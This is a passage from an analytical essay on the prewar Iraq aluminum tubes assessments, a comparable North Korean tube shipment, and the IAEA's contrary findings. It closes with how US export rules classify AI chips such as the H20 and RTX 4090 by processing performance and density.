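That explanation is plausible, although much of it comes from officials' accounts of their own fear of a superior. The homemade tubes show that Iraq was so short of rocket tubes that it made inferior ones at considerable cost and used them in rockets. They could hardly have been for centrifuges, since the IAEA judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could flow-form aluminum consistently to the tolerances an enrichment rotor requires. The episode confirms that Iraq over-specified the imported tubes, but gives no reason to connect the excess with enrichment.

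Iraq also wrongly told the IAEA, in a letter of March 6, 2003, that rockets made from its 1980s tubes had met the stricter specifications set in 2000. A quality-control document that the Survey Group captured shows much looser limits for the old tubes. Whether it was a lie or the result of careless measurement, the claim made the 2000 specifications look less new than they were. This was a reason to give Iraq's drawings more weight than its explanations.

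In another account that nobody confirmed, Huwaysh said that after the seizure he ordered Baqi to find a metal strong enough for the rocket but free of nuclear controls. Baqi denied receiving such an order. When investigators showed Huwaysh a fax from 2003 that still specified the controlled alloy, he insisted it was a mistake. A rocket builder would have had good reason to give such an order, since using a different metal could help get his tubes past customs officers looking for centrifuge parts. But the group had other reasons to doubt Huwaysh, who often contradicted everyone else.

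The inquiry about 84 mm tubes would have been a far stronger sign than any of the five if Iraq had made it, because no builder of 81 mm rockets would ask for tubes that size. But the Survey Group could not tie the inquiry to Iraq, and somebody else probably made it, so it is weak evidence about Iraq. The information came from a foreign intelligence service in mid-2004, long after the prewar judgments.

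### Aluminum tubes for North Korea

In April 2003, a few weeks after the invasion of Iraq, another consignment of aluminum tubes raised the same suspicion. According to the prosecutors' account in DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003), the German company Optronic had shipped 214 tubes bound for North Korea. They were stopped aboard a French freighter at the Egyptian port of Damietta after German intelligence alerted the French authorities. The head of Optronic, Hans-Werner Truppel, went on trial in Stuttgart that October with two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm, who had declared the tubes as goods for China's aircraft industry. Prosecutors called that story implausible. The main suspect was charged with shipping the tubes without a government permit, and German authorities believed that a North Korean state company had ordered them, according to OODA Loop (2003). Truppel's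 lawyers accused the authorities of entrapment, but the court immediately dismissed the claim.

The indirect signs in this case are much like those in Iraq's. They include an unlicensed purchase through private firms, a false story about civilian transport and a government with nuclear ambitions. An analyst who relied on those signs would have had to reach the same conclusion about both countries.

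Albright had rejected the centrifuge theory for Iraq's tubes, but he accepted that North Korea's could be centrifuge parts. He wrote in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* (2007) that, unlike Iraq's tubes, they were consistent with a known component, the outer casing of a P-2. The P-2 is a Pakistani centrifuge whose rotor spins inside a stationary housing. The Belfer Center's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* gives the weight of the blocked shipment as 22 tons, or about 100 kg a tube, some fifty times the weight of one of Iraq's.

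North Korea also had the machine that the tubes fitted. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) recounts that Pakistan had supplied about two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, although sources date the delivery anywhere from the late 1990s to 2002. North Korean engineers could therefore have been copying a working design, whereas Iraq's engineers would have had to invent a centrifuge around an 81 mm rocket tube. In terms of the likelihood ratio, someone building P-2 centrifuges would quite likely order tubes of that size, and nobody had identified another North Korean product that needed them the way the Nasser 81 rocket needed Iraq's.

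North Korea's other purchases also suggested a centrifuge program. It tried to buy two frequency converters, which power centrifuge motors, from a Japanese firm in 1999, and three more in 2003. It also acquired equipment suited to feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and removing it. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* reports that it bought 150 tons of aluminum tubing for centrifuge housings from a Russian trader. These items are separate parts of one system, so they corroborate one another better than a tube's tolerance and price do, because a tight tolerance itself raises the price. US intelligence looked for a similar pattern of purchases in Iraq and did not find one.

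The strength of the metal was not a reliable sign of purpose in this case. Albright describes the North Korean tubes as 6000-series aluminum, and says elsewhere that 7075 is about 50 percent stronger than such alloys. That would put the tubes at roughly 380 MPa, below the 460 MPa threshold in the suppliers' aluminum entry. Other accounts call the tubes high-strength, so this is uncertain, but a casing does not spin and so does not need as strong an alloy. If Albright is right about the metal, the entry covered Iraq's rocket tubes but not the North Korean tubes, which were probably for centrifuges.

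The fit with a P-2 casing did not establish who would use the tubes or whether a centrifuge plant existed. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Officials told Albright that the most important evidence was North Korea's effort to buy thousands of tubes from Germany and Russia. He objected that such tubes were easy to obtain and were, by themselves, weak evidence of whether a plant existed or when it would be ready. North Korea might have stored them because it could not make the rest of the centrifuge, or dropped its plans after early preparations. One European intelligence agency believed at the time that North Korea was buying the tubes for somebody else.

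Later evidence supported the identification of the machine more clearly than it supported the CIA's timetable. In 2008 North Korea gave American experts aluminum tubing to show that it was not enriching uranium. US scientists found traces of enriched uranium on the tubing, though the Belfer Center notes that specialists disagreed about where the traces came from. In November 2010 North Korea showed an American delegation a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker (2010), who led the delegation, estimated from an observation window that each was about 20 cm across and 1.8 meters tall, and concluded that they were P-2 machines.

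His hosts said construction had begun only in April 2009, years after the CIA had expected the plant to be running. Even so, Albright's doubts about a large plant may have gone too far. According to Heinonen, Albright later counted purchases from around 2002 and 2003 that could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 P-2-type machines. Heinonen adds that there was no evidence of North Korea buying the special steel that P-2 rotors require.

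## How US agencies and the IAEA reached opposite answers

By the autumn of 2002, US intelligence agencies and the IAEA both knew the tubes' dimensions and knew that Iraq had declared in 1996 that it had tubes of the same size for its rockets. Within six months they had reached opposite conclusions about what the new tubes were for. The US agencies argued over one another's papers in Washington and recorded which agencies disagreed. The IAEA's inspectors went to the rocket factory and the trading companies in Iraq and questioned the people who had written the specifications.

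### How the October 2002 estimate came together

In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on the use of force, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. An estimate carries more weight than a paper from any one agency. The officials in charge had only weeks, so they built the text from existing papers. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the passage on the tubes came from a CIA paper of the same month, *Iraq's Hunt for Aluminum Tubes*. DOE's analysts, who disagreed with the CIA about the tubes, therefore had to argue against a draft that used the CIA's text.

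The analysts met on September 25 to review it. The CIA and the DIA supported the centrifuge theory. According to the WMD Commission, so did the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that interprets satellite imagery. The DIA represented the Army's rocket experts at NGIC, who did not attend. DOE and INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, dissented.

That made four agencies to two, so the estimate gave the centrifuge theory as the view of "most agencies". The count was a poor measure of the evidence because the disagreement was mainly between two groups of specialists, and other agencies followed one or the other. Two of the four had no special knowledge of centrifuges or rockets, and the DIA's analysts had found the CIA's presentation "very compelling" as early as August 2001. On the other side, INR had largely adopted DOE's technical view.

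Most of the agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that the tubes were "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment program. In the declassified summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), they warned that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. This went much further than their December 2001 estimate on foreign missiles, in which they had written only that Iraq's recent purchases suggested "possible preparation" for a renewed enrichment program.

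The Senate committee called the dates in the new estimate unclear and confusing. The agencies wrote that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear program soon after the inspectors left in December 1998, and they had long held that Iraq would then need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. That would have meant a bomb by about 2005, but they gave 2007 to 2009. The national intelligence officer for nuclear programs later explained that Iraq had started some "efforts" in 1999, but that the five to seven years were counted from 2002.

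The agencies also cited Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the tubes. That claim came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service, and two CIA officers who had attended the meeting with the service remembered the exchange differently. The estimate did not mention this doubt. Even a reliable report would not have been evidence for centrifuges over rockets, because Jordan had seized the first shipment a year earlier and Saddam could have followed the next one closely whichever use he intended. The agencies had a similar report about the deputy prime minister, but he also ran the arms commission buying the tubes.

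### What the dissenters argued

DOE and INR each wrote a long dissent on the tubes, but they disagreed about whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. DOE believed that it was, for reasons other than the tubes. INR wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear program, and it would not guess when such a program had begun or when it might produce a weapon. The table compares DOE's reasons with what the Senate committee and the WMD Commission later found.

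| DOE's other grounds | What the reviews found |
|---|---|
| Attempts to buy magnets and a magnet production line | Most reporting connected the magnets with Iraq's missiles; the former enrichment staff at the plant had worked on electromagnetic separation, not centrifuges |
| Attempts to buy high-speed balancing machines | The machines had ordinary uses, and no report named a nuclear buyer |
| Efforts to rebuild a staff of nuclear scientists | Iraq had kept its specialists together, but the reports showed no recent reassignments to nuclear work |
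| Activity at suspect sites | Iraq had gathered scientists there before 1998; there was some new construction, but no sign of nuclear work |
| Attempts to buy uranium in Africa | The main reports rested on forged documents |

The WMD Commission called DOE's position flawed, and that judgment seems right. No other agency gave much weight to the uranium reports, and the rest of the evidence was thin. A former senior intelligence officer told the commission that DOE's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The DOE analyst who attended the September meeting denied that anyone had pressured the department, but conceded that DOE had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

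DOE also weakened its dissent on the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. The tubes were the main evidence for a revived program, so an agency that rejected that evidence had reason to doubt the program too. In the key judgments, DOE's view was a single sentence in parentheses that began with its agreement about the program. A hurried reader could conclude that the argument over the tubes was a technical side issue.

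The agencies had a standing body for nuclear questions, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee. It had assessed Iraq's ability to revive its program in 1994, 1997 and 1999, but it issued no judgment on the tubes before the estimate. The CIA relied instead on contractors it had chosen itself, including the red team, which saw only the CIA's material. The Senate committee asked the CIA's centrifuge analyst why the agency had left DOE out of its spin tests. He answered that the CIA had paid for the tests and added, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The joint committee might have been just as divided, but its members would at least have read DOE's rocket data alongside the CIA's case.

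Many analysts never saw the CIA's case while the agency was developing it. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers that discussed the tubes, and most went only to senior policymakers. The papers added no new technical argument. The WMD Commission noted that repeated reports on one subject can look like accumulating evidence even when they all have the same source. George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he had not known of the dispute until mid-September 2002, about a year and a half after it began. The Senate committee concluded that until then he could only have given the president the CIA's side, although the CIA had told policymakers that the agencies disagreed.

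Allied services were more cautious. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought the tubes would suit a centrifuge after some modification, but noted that no definitive intelligence tied them to a nuclear program. Australian assessments were "inconsistent and changeable", according to a description that the WMD Commission quotes.

### How the cover story theory absorbed contrary evidence

The CIA adopted NGIC's view that the rocket explanation was a cover story. In a memorandum for senior officials, the CIA wrote that Iraq had established a cover story to hide the tubes' nuclear use and might be exploiting press reports of the disagreement among US agencies. By this reasoning, DOE's doubts became suspect once newspapers printed them, because Iraq could be repeating them. The CIA acknowledged that it had little information about Iraq's programs, but attributed this partly to Iraq's skill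 at hiding them.

With these explanations, analysts could treat a report that pointed to centrifuges as support for their theory, a report that pointed to rockets as a sign that Iraq was lying, and a lack of reports as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. The WMD Commission concluded that they had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". It traced the error to a reasonable starting assumption, that Iraq probably still wanted a bomb, which analysts came to hold so firmly that they in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no program.

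To test the theory that Iraq had invented the rocket explanation, the analysts could have written down in advance what evidence a real rocket program would leave and a cover story would not. They could then have looked for that evidence, such as engineering drawings from before the seizure or minutes in which rocket designers argued about tolerances. Finding such papers would have counted against the theory, though Iraq could still have planned to divert some tubes to centrifuges.

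Papers that carried the CIA's view up through the government also tended to leave out the dissents. In December 2002 the CIA prepared a paper on Iraq's new weapons declaration to the UN. Under the title "U.S. Analysis", it criticized Iraq for failing to explain the tubes but did not mention that DOE and INR thought they were for rockets. Analysts from both agencies had helped review the declaration but had gone home before the CIA wrote up its points. An INR analyst complained by e-mail after the paper had gone to the president, and a second version a week later still left out the dissents. A DOE analyst replied to his INR colleague that officials who tried to turn strong statements into decisive ones would make the administration "look foolish – i.e. the tubes and Niger!"

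### Powell's speech of February 5, 2003

Colin Powell told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes. He said most US experts thought they were for centrifuges, while other experts and the Iraqis said they were for rockets. He called it uncontroversial that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges and that it had no right to buy them at all. Neither point helped to decide between the two uses, so he relied on the tubes' tolerances and finish, saying he spoke as an old soldier rather than a centrifuge expert. He also mentioned Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, and concluded that Saddam was trying to gain the ability to make material for a bomb.

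Powell disclosed more about the disagreement than the December paper had, but he did not tell the Council that the "other experts" included the Department of Energy's centrifuge specialists and his own department's intelligence bureau.

He had tried to keep weak claims out of the speech. He spent the days before it at CIA headquarters, going through the text with officials from the CIA, the State Department and the White House. CIA analysts told the Senate committee that he did not want to use anything the intelligence agencies' analysts would not support. The CIA removed items the White House had added that relied on a single uncorroborated source, and the claim about African uranium never entered the drafts. But nobody doubted that Iraq had tried to buy the tubes, so checking sources could not catch the weak point, which was the inference about what they were for. The CIA had drawn that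 inference and was also supplying and clearing the text.

### How the inspectors investigated

When the IAEA's inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 let them enter any site, demand documents and interview people in private. By March 7, 2003, they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, many without warning. They sampled air, water, soil and plants to look for traces of nuclear work, and drove a vehicle with radiation detectors about 2,000 km in three weeks. The samples and radiation surveys could not show what a tube was for, but they might have detected a centrifuge plant that had started to process uranium.

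The inspectors began with the use Iraq had declared for the tubes. They confirmed that the rocket program was real and collected samples of the old tubes, and Iraq promised samples of the tubes prospective suppliers had sent. They asked why Iraq had wanted such tight tolerances and obtained design documents, purchasing records and the minutes of the committees that had changed the rocket's specifications.

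Iraq had supplied most of these papers, so the inspectors compared different kinds of records to check whether they were genuine. IAEA officials told the Senate committee that every request to change a tolerance had gone to the responsible minister, and that a matching request had been sent to possible suppliers each time. This helped because Iraq could not alter requests that foreign companies had already received, even if it had forged its own minutes. The engineer who had tightened the tolerances also gave an account that fitted the records.

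The inspectors examined the possible use in centrifuges just as closely. The IAEA had an international team of specialists who had made centrifuges assess whether Iraq could turn the tubes into working machines. Customs investigators and computer forensic experts searched trading companies to learn how Iraq bought goods. During one inspection related to the tubes, inspectors found documents on the purchase of carbon fiber, which Iraq had used in its best rotors before 1991. They compared the fiber's specifications with what a rotor needs, saw the fiber in use elsewhere and took samples. By February 14 the IAEA could report that the fiber did not appear to be for enrichment.

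The IAEA's specialists verified that none of the magnets Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge bearing, and that Iraq had used earlier magnets in missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. They assessed Iraq's capability separately and judged that it probably knew how to make magnets that would work in a centrifuge, so the IAEA planned to keep monitoring equipment that could make them.

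The inspectors were also quicker to expose the forged papers about uranium from Niger. The US embassy in Rome had received copies on October 9, 2002, and INR soon warned other agencies that the papers looked doubtful, but the CIA did not examine them closely. The United States passed them to the IAEA on February 4, 2003. The IAEA compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and told US officials on March 3 that they were forgeries. One of the papers gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

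### How the IAEA's wording changed

The IAEA reported to the Security Council three times in six weeks, and its conclusion about the tubes changed each time.

| Report | On rockets | On centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | The specifications "appear to be consistent" with rockets | Iraq could modify the tubes, but they were "not directly suitable"; the agency had not finished assessing whether Iraq meant to do so |
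| February 14 | Inspectors had verified that Iraq was making the rockets | The agency was "still exploring" whether the tubes were for centrifuges, and wanted an explanation of the tolerances |
| March 7 | The records gave a "coherent picture" of the purchases, the intended use and the changes in tolerances | A link to centrifuges was "not likely", and it was "highly unlikely" that Iraq could have managed the redesign |

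In January the IAEA wrote that the tubes appeared at first sight to be for rockets. Its February statement was more guarded, although inspectors had by then confirmed the rocket program. The program's existence did not explain the tubes' tolerances, which Powell had stressed nine days before the statement. The agency became more definite only after it had the committee records and the judgment of its centrifuge specialists.

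Even in March, ElBaradei left some room for doubt and told the Council that the agency would keep investigating. IAEA officials later told Senate staff that they could not rule out that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. But they had found many inconsistencies in the centrifuge theory, while the rocket theory was consistent with everything they had seen in Iraq.

### The case against trusting the inspectors

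Powell answered ElBaradei at the same meeting. According to the United Nations (2003) record, he said that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear program, then discovered that it did. Now that the IAEA was reaching a similar conclusion, he said, it should be cautious and keep the question open. He added that a European country where Iraq had shopped for tubes had supplied evidence that use in unguided rockets could not justify the tubes' tolerances.

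The remark about tolerances repeated the old argument about over-specification, and the inspectors had just told the Council how the tolerances had come about. The point about 1991 was more serious, because before the Gulf War Iraq had run a large secret enrichment effort while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared nuclear material. Iraq then hid equipment and documents from the new inspections and did not disclose its program more fully until 1995, after Hussein Kamil, who had run it, defected. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq never gave the inspectors a full set of the centrifuge documents it had obtained from German engineers. A skeptic could fairly ask how the IAEA knew it had seen all the papers this time.

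The interviews also had limits. The first two people the IAEA asked to see privately refused to speak without an Iraqi official present. By mid-February four people had given interviews without an official, but they had taped them, presumably so that they could show what they had said. No one spoke without either a tape or an escort until the last days before the March report, when two people did. In January inspectors had also found some 2,000 pages in a scientist's home, mostly about lasers and their use in enriching uranium. The pages did not change the agency's conclusions, but they showed that relevant papers could be in private hands.

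US agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission quotes a later admission that the program went far beyond what "any intelligence organization" had assessed. This shared failure was a reason to distrust confident statements from either side, but not to prefer the CIA's view to the IAEA's.

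The IAEA's powers had changed as well. Before 1991 its inspectors mainly checked nuclear material that Iraq had declared, at places that Iraq had declared. After the war they could go where they chose. By the time they left in 1998 they had removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material they knew of and had dismantled Iraq's means of making more. The effect of this change on the value of a negative finding is easy to calculate, if one assumes that inspectors would not report a program that did not exist:

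odds of a hidden program after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − chance that inspectors would have found it)

The figures here are invented for illustration. If inspectors limited to declared sites had a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden program, finding nothing would reduce the odds that one existed by 10 percent. If inspectors with the wider powers had a 70 percent chance, finding nothing would reduce those odds by 70 percent. The failure of 1991 came under inspections limited to declared sites. It could justify a lower estimate of the chance of detection in 2003, but it could not justify disregarding the new finding.

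Explaining the tubes also required less searching for hidden sites than showing that Iraq had no program at all. The inspectors were investigating a specific purchase, and they had records, witnesses and a factory that used such tubes. They could be fairly sure about the tubes even if Iraq was hiding something else.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam and search government buildings without asking permission. It reached the same conclusion about the tubes as the IAEA. Iraq could not have used the tubes for enrichment without a project to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminum rotor. The group looked for such a project and found none.

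On the wider question that had divided INR from the other agencies, the group concluded that Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear program had been decaying since the program ended in 1991. Bombing had destroyed many of the facilities, and many scientists had left for better-paid work abroad. The only offer of uranium the group found came from a Ugandan businessman who approached Iraq's embassy in Nairobi in 2001. The embassy told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions.

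Some of the findings partly supported the earlier suspicions. Saddam remained interested in restarting a nuclear program after sanctions ended. In the late 1990s he raised salaries at the Atomic Energy Commission and the arms commission, where many former nuclear staff worked. In the year before the war, the arms commission improved some technologies that could have helped a centrifuge program, though the group found no sign that this was the purpose. Former senior officials said Iraq could not have restarted the program in 2002 even if Saddam had ordered it. These officials had reasons to play down the danger, but their account is consistent with the industrial decay the IAEA had reported before the war.

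### The inquiries and the question of political pressure

In July 2004, the Senate committee concluded that the prewar information indicated the tubes were for rockets and that the intelligence did not support the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It endorsed INR's dissent almost word for word. It also found that the estimate's conclusions on Iraq's weapons "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying reports, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

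The WMD Commission, co-chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, recognized that the agencies had few sources in Iraq but did not accept this as an excuse for getting the tubes wrong. It wrote that whether a tube suited a rocket or a centrifuge was largely a technical question, and that the critical facts were "known or knowable". Levi thought that such technical errors had received too little attention in a debate about bad sources and political exaggeration. The commission also noted that by March 2005 the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but that the agency had still not published a correction.

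The commission found no evidence that political pressure had shaped the prewar assessments, and reported that every analyst denied changing a judgment because of it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, reached the same conclusion from the Senate report. But *Intelligence Failures* (2004), a set of excerpts published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, said that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

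The CIA first called the tubes centrifuge parts in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks and long before the campaign for war, so pressure for an invasion cannot explain where that belief came from. Such pressure could help explain why the judgments hardened during 2002, or why DOE accepted such thin evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its program. Analysts' denials that they were pressured are some evidence against this, but they are not conclusive, because people can adjust to what their superiors expect without receiving an order or noticing the change.

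The critics also objected to how officials presented the intelligence, which the finding about analysts did not address. A week before Congress was due to vote, the CIA released a public version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between it and the classified text. Readers learned that some specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists worked for DOE and the State Department. The White House did not release the key judgments, including INR's dissent, until July 2003. The Australian Parliament later reprinted them, marking the words missing from the public version. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that seeks the release of government records, asked for the whole estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

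The Arms Control Association likewise criticized administration officials for playing down the dissents. The Senate committee did not settle that charge in its 2004 report because it had left officials' public statements for a second stage of its inquiry. In 2008 it found that the statements about a nuclear program generally matched the agencies' estimates but did not convey how much the agencies disagreed. That finding fits Powell's speech fairly well, although he did mention a disagreement. An official could therefore mislead the public about the strength of the evidence even if no one had pressed analysts to change their assessments.

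### Why the IAEA's finding did not change the decision

The IAEA could report to the Security Council, but its finding did not bind any government. Congress had authorized force in October 2002, before the inspectors returned. In Washington, intelligence assessments, most of which went only to senior policymakers, rejected the IAEA's conclusions about the tubes. Those policymakers could choose between an international agency they distrusted and the majority view of their own agencies.

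The tubes were only one part of the case for war. The October estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and the US government also accused Iraq of hiding chemical weapons and banned missiles. Even an official who accepted that the tubes were for rockets could cite DOE's view, based on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

Powell also told the Council on March 7 that what mattered was whether Iraq had decided to cooperate fully, not how many inspectors there were or how much time they had. He thought Iraq had made concessions only because a large army stood nearby. By that standard, an accurate answer about the tubes did little to help Iraq, since inspectors had needed months of visits and repeated requests to get it. The foreign ministers of France, Germany, Russia and China argued from the same reports that inspections were working and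 should continue. Hans Blix, who led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months, but the United States and Britain were not willing to wait that long.

The final report was easier to disregard because it came less than two weeks before the invasion. But the IAEA had already told the Council on January 27 that the tubes appeared to be for rockets, nine days before Powell argued that they were for centrifuges.

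## How US export rules classify AI chips near the threshold

Anyone with a sample of Iraq's tubes could measure their strength and diameter, but could not tell from those figures whether Iraq wanted them for rockets or centrifuges. US export rules for AI chips rely more on measurement. A chip's rated speed largely determines whether the rules cover it, and since January 2026 it has also affected how officials treat requests to sell the chip to China. The rules still include a test of purpose, and chip makers have designed several products to fall just below the measured limits.

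The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that maintains the control list, created two entries for AI hardware in October 2022. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, along with circuit boards and other computer parts. Sellers need a license to export these items to China and many other destinations unless an exception applies.

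### How the chip entry works

The full text of 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

AI programs consist largely of steps in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the data sheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on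 16-bit numbers. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts.

The second measure relates TPP to the size of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. Paragraph a of the entry covers more powerful chips than paragraph b does.

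| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Chips not for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Covered |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Not covered if TPP is under 4,800 |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Not covered |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Not covered if TPP is under 4,800 |

The last column comes from a note that excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. The entry therefore tests both a chip's specifications and the purpose it was designed for. It covers no chips with a TPP below 1,600. Between 1,600 and 4,800, it covers a sufficiently dense chip made for data centers but not an identical chip made for games. From 4,800 upward, it covers both, and purpose affects only which exceptions the seller can use.

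The word "or" in "designed or marketed" makes the exclusion narrow. A chip designed for games loses the exclusion if it is marketed for data centers. The note does not specify whose marketing counts, so it is unclear whether a chip keeps the exclusion when its maker advertises it to gamers and a server company advertises it to data centers.

### Why the entry measures density

The first version of the entry, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded 4,800 on an earlier form of the TPP measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 AI chips for the Chinese market. It slowed their links to 400 GB/s but left their arithmetic speed for AI work almost unchanged. Nvidia could therefore still sell the H800 in China without a license, even though the chip's TPP was nearly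 16,000, more than three times the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the entry a year later, after learning that uncontrolled chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". As the National Law Review noted, removing link speed from the entry brought both chips under control. Confusingly, the bureau wrote in answer to a comment that it had kept the transfer-rate parameter, but the revised entry does not contain one.

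The bureau added performance density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a maker divides a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimeters into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 2,000, well below 4,800, but its area has shrunk in proportion, so its density is still 7.5. Paragraph a.2 therefore covers all three if the maker designed them for data centers. It does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, but a buyer would have to connect at least four of those to match the original chip's TPP.

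### Four chips near a limit

The table applies the formulas to four chips, using the makers' published figures or, for the H20, widely reported ones. The entry uses the figure for "dense" calculations, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Makers often advertise a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero.

| | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
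|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 148 | 330.3 | 989.5 | 1,307.4 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 5,285 | 15,832 | 20,918 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 609 mm² | Not needed | Not needed |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 8.7 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s |
| Covered by 3A090 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A chip's classification can depend on whether the exporter calculates TPP from the dense or the sparse rate. The H200's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which would give a TPP of 31,664. The dense rate is half that, so the correct TPP is 15,832. An exporter who used the sparse rate would wrongly place the H200 above the 21,000 limit that the bureau introduced in January 2026.

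### The H20, just below the entry

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. The chip uses the same large die as the H100, with many of its processing units switched off. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b.1, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold in paragraph b.2. Switched-off circuits still count as die area, so the large die lowered the chip's density. On a die half the size, the same TPP would have given a density of 5.8, and the entry would have covered the chip.

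The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, which makes it much worse for training large models. It is much better suited to running models that somebody has already trained. To produce each token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model adds to its answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so the speed of the memory can matter more than the speed of the arithmetic. As a simplified example, take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all:

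maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

The H20 could produce at most about 57 tokens per second for one user (4,000 ÷ 70), while an H100 with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s could produce about 48. A chip with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP could therefore outperform it at a commercially important job, though arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because they can share each reading of the model. The H20 also had links of 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Nvidia could include them because the 2023 revision had removed the limit on link speed.

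On April 15, 2025, Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government now required a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government imposed the requirement under a separate power to inform a company that particular sales need a license, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. It cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

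Under the bureau's definition, a supercomputer is a system that can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, or half as many 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so about 4,550 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold. They would fill around 570 eight-chip servers, a realistic number for a large data center. A single H20 could therefore fall outside the chip entry while a few thousand together came under a rule about end use. As with the suppliers' guidelines on aluminum, the risk of diversion was enough for a licensing decision, and the government did not have to show that any particular buyer planned such a machine.

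Nvidia expected the license requirement for its H20 chip to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that US controls had failed because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company it would grant H20 licenses, although the chip's specifications had not changed.

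### The RTX 4090, a gaming card above the line

Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 as a graphics card for gaming and video editing at home. Its TPP of 5,285 is 10 percent above the 4,800 threshold, so paragraph a.1 covers it regardless of its purpose.

That result depends on the instruction to use the highest figure. Nvidia publishes two dense rates for 16-bit multiplication on this card because the chip can keep the running total at two levels of precision. The more precise method runs at 165.2 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of 2,643 and exclude the card as a gaming product. The faster method gives a TPP of 5,285. The exporter has to use the faster rate because the entry counts the bits in the numbers being multiplied, not those in the running total.

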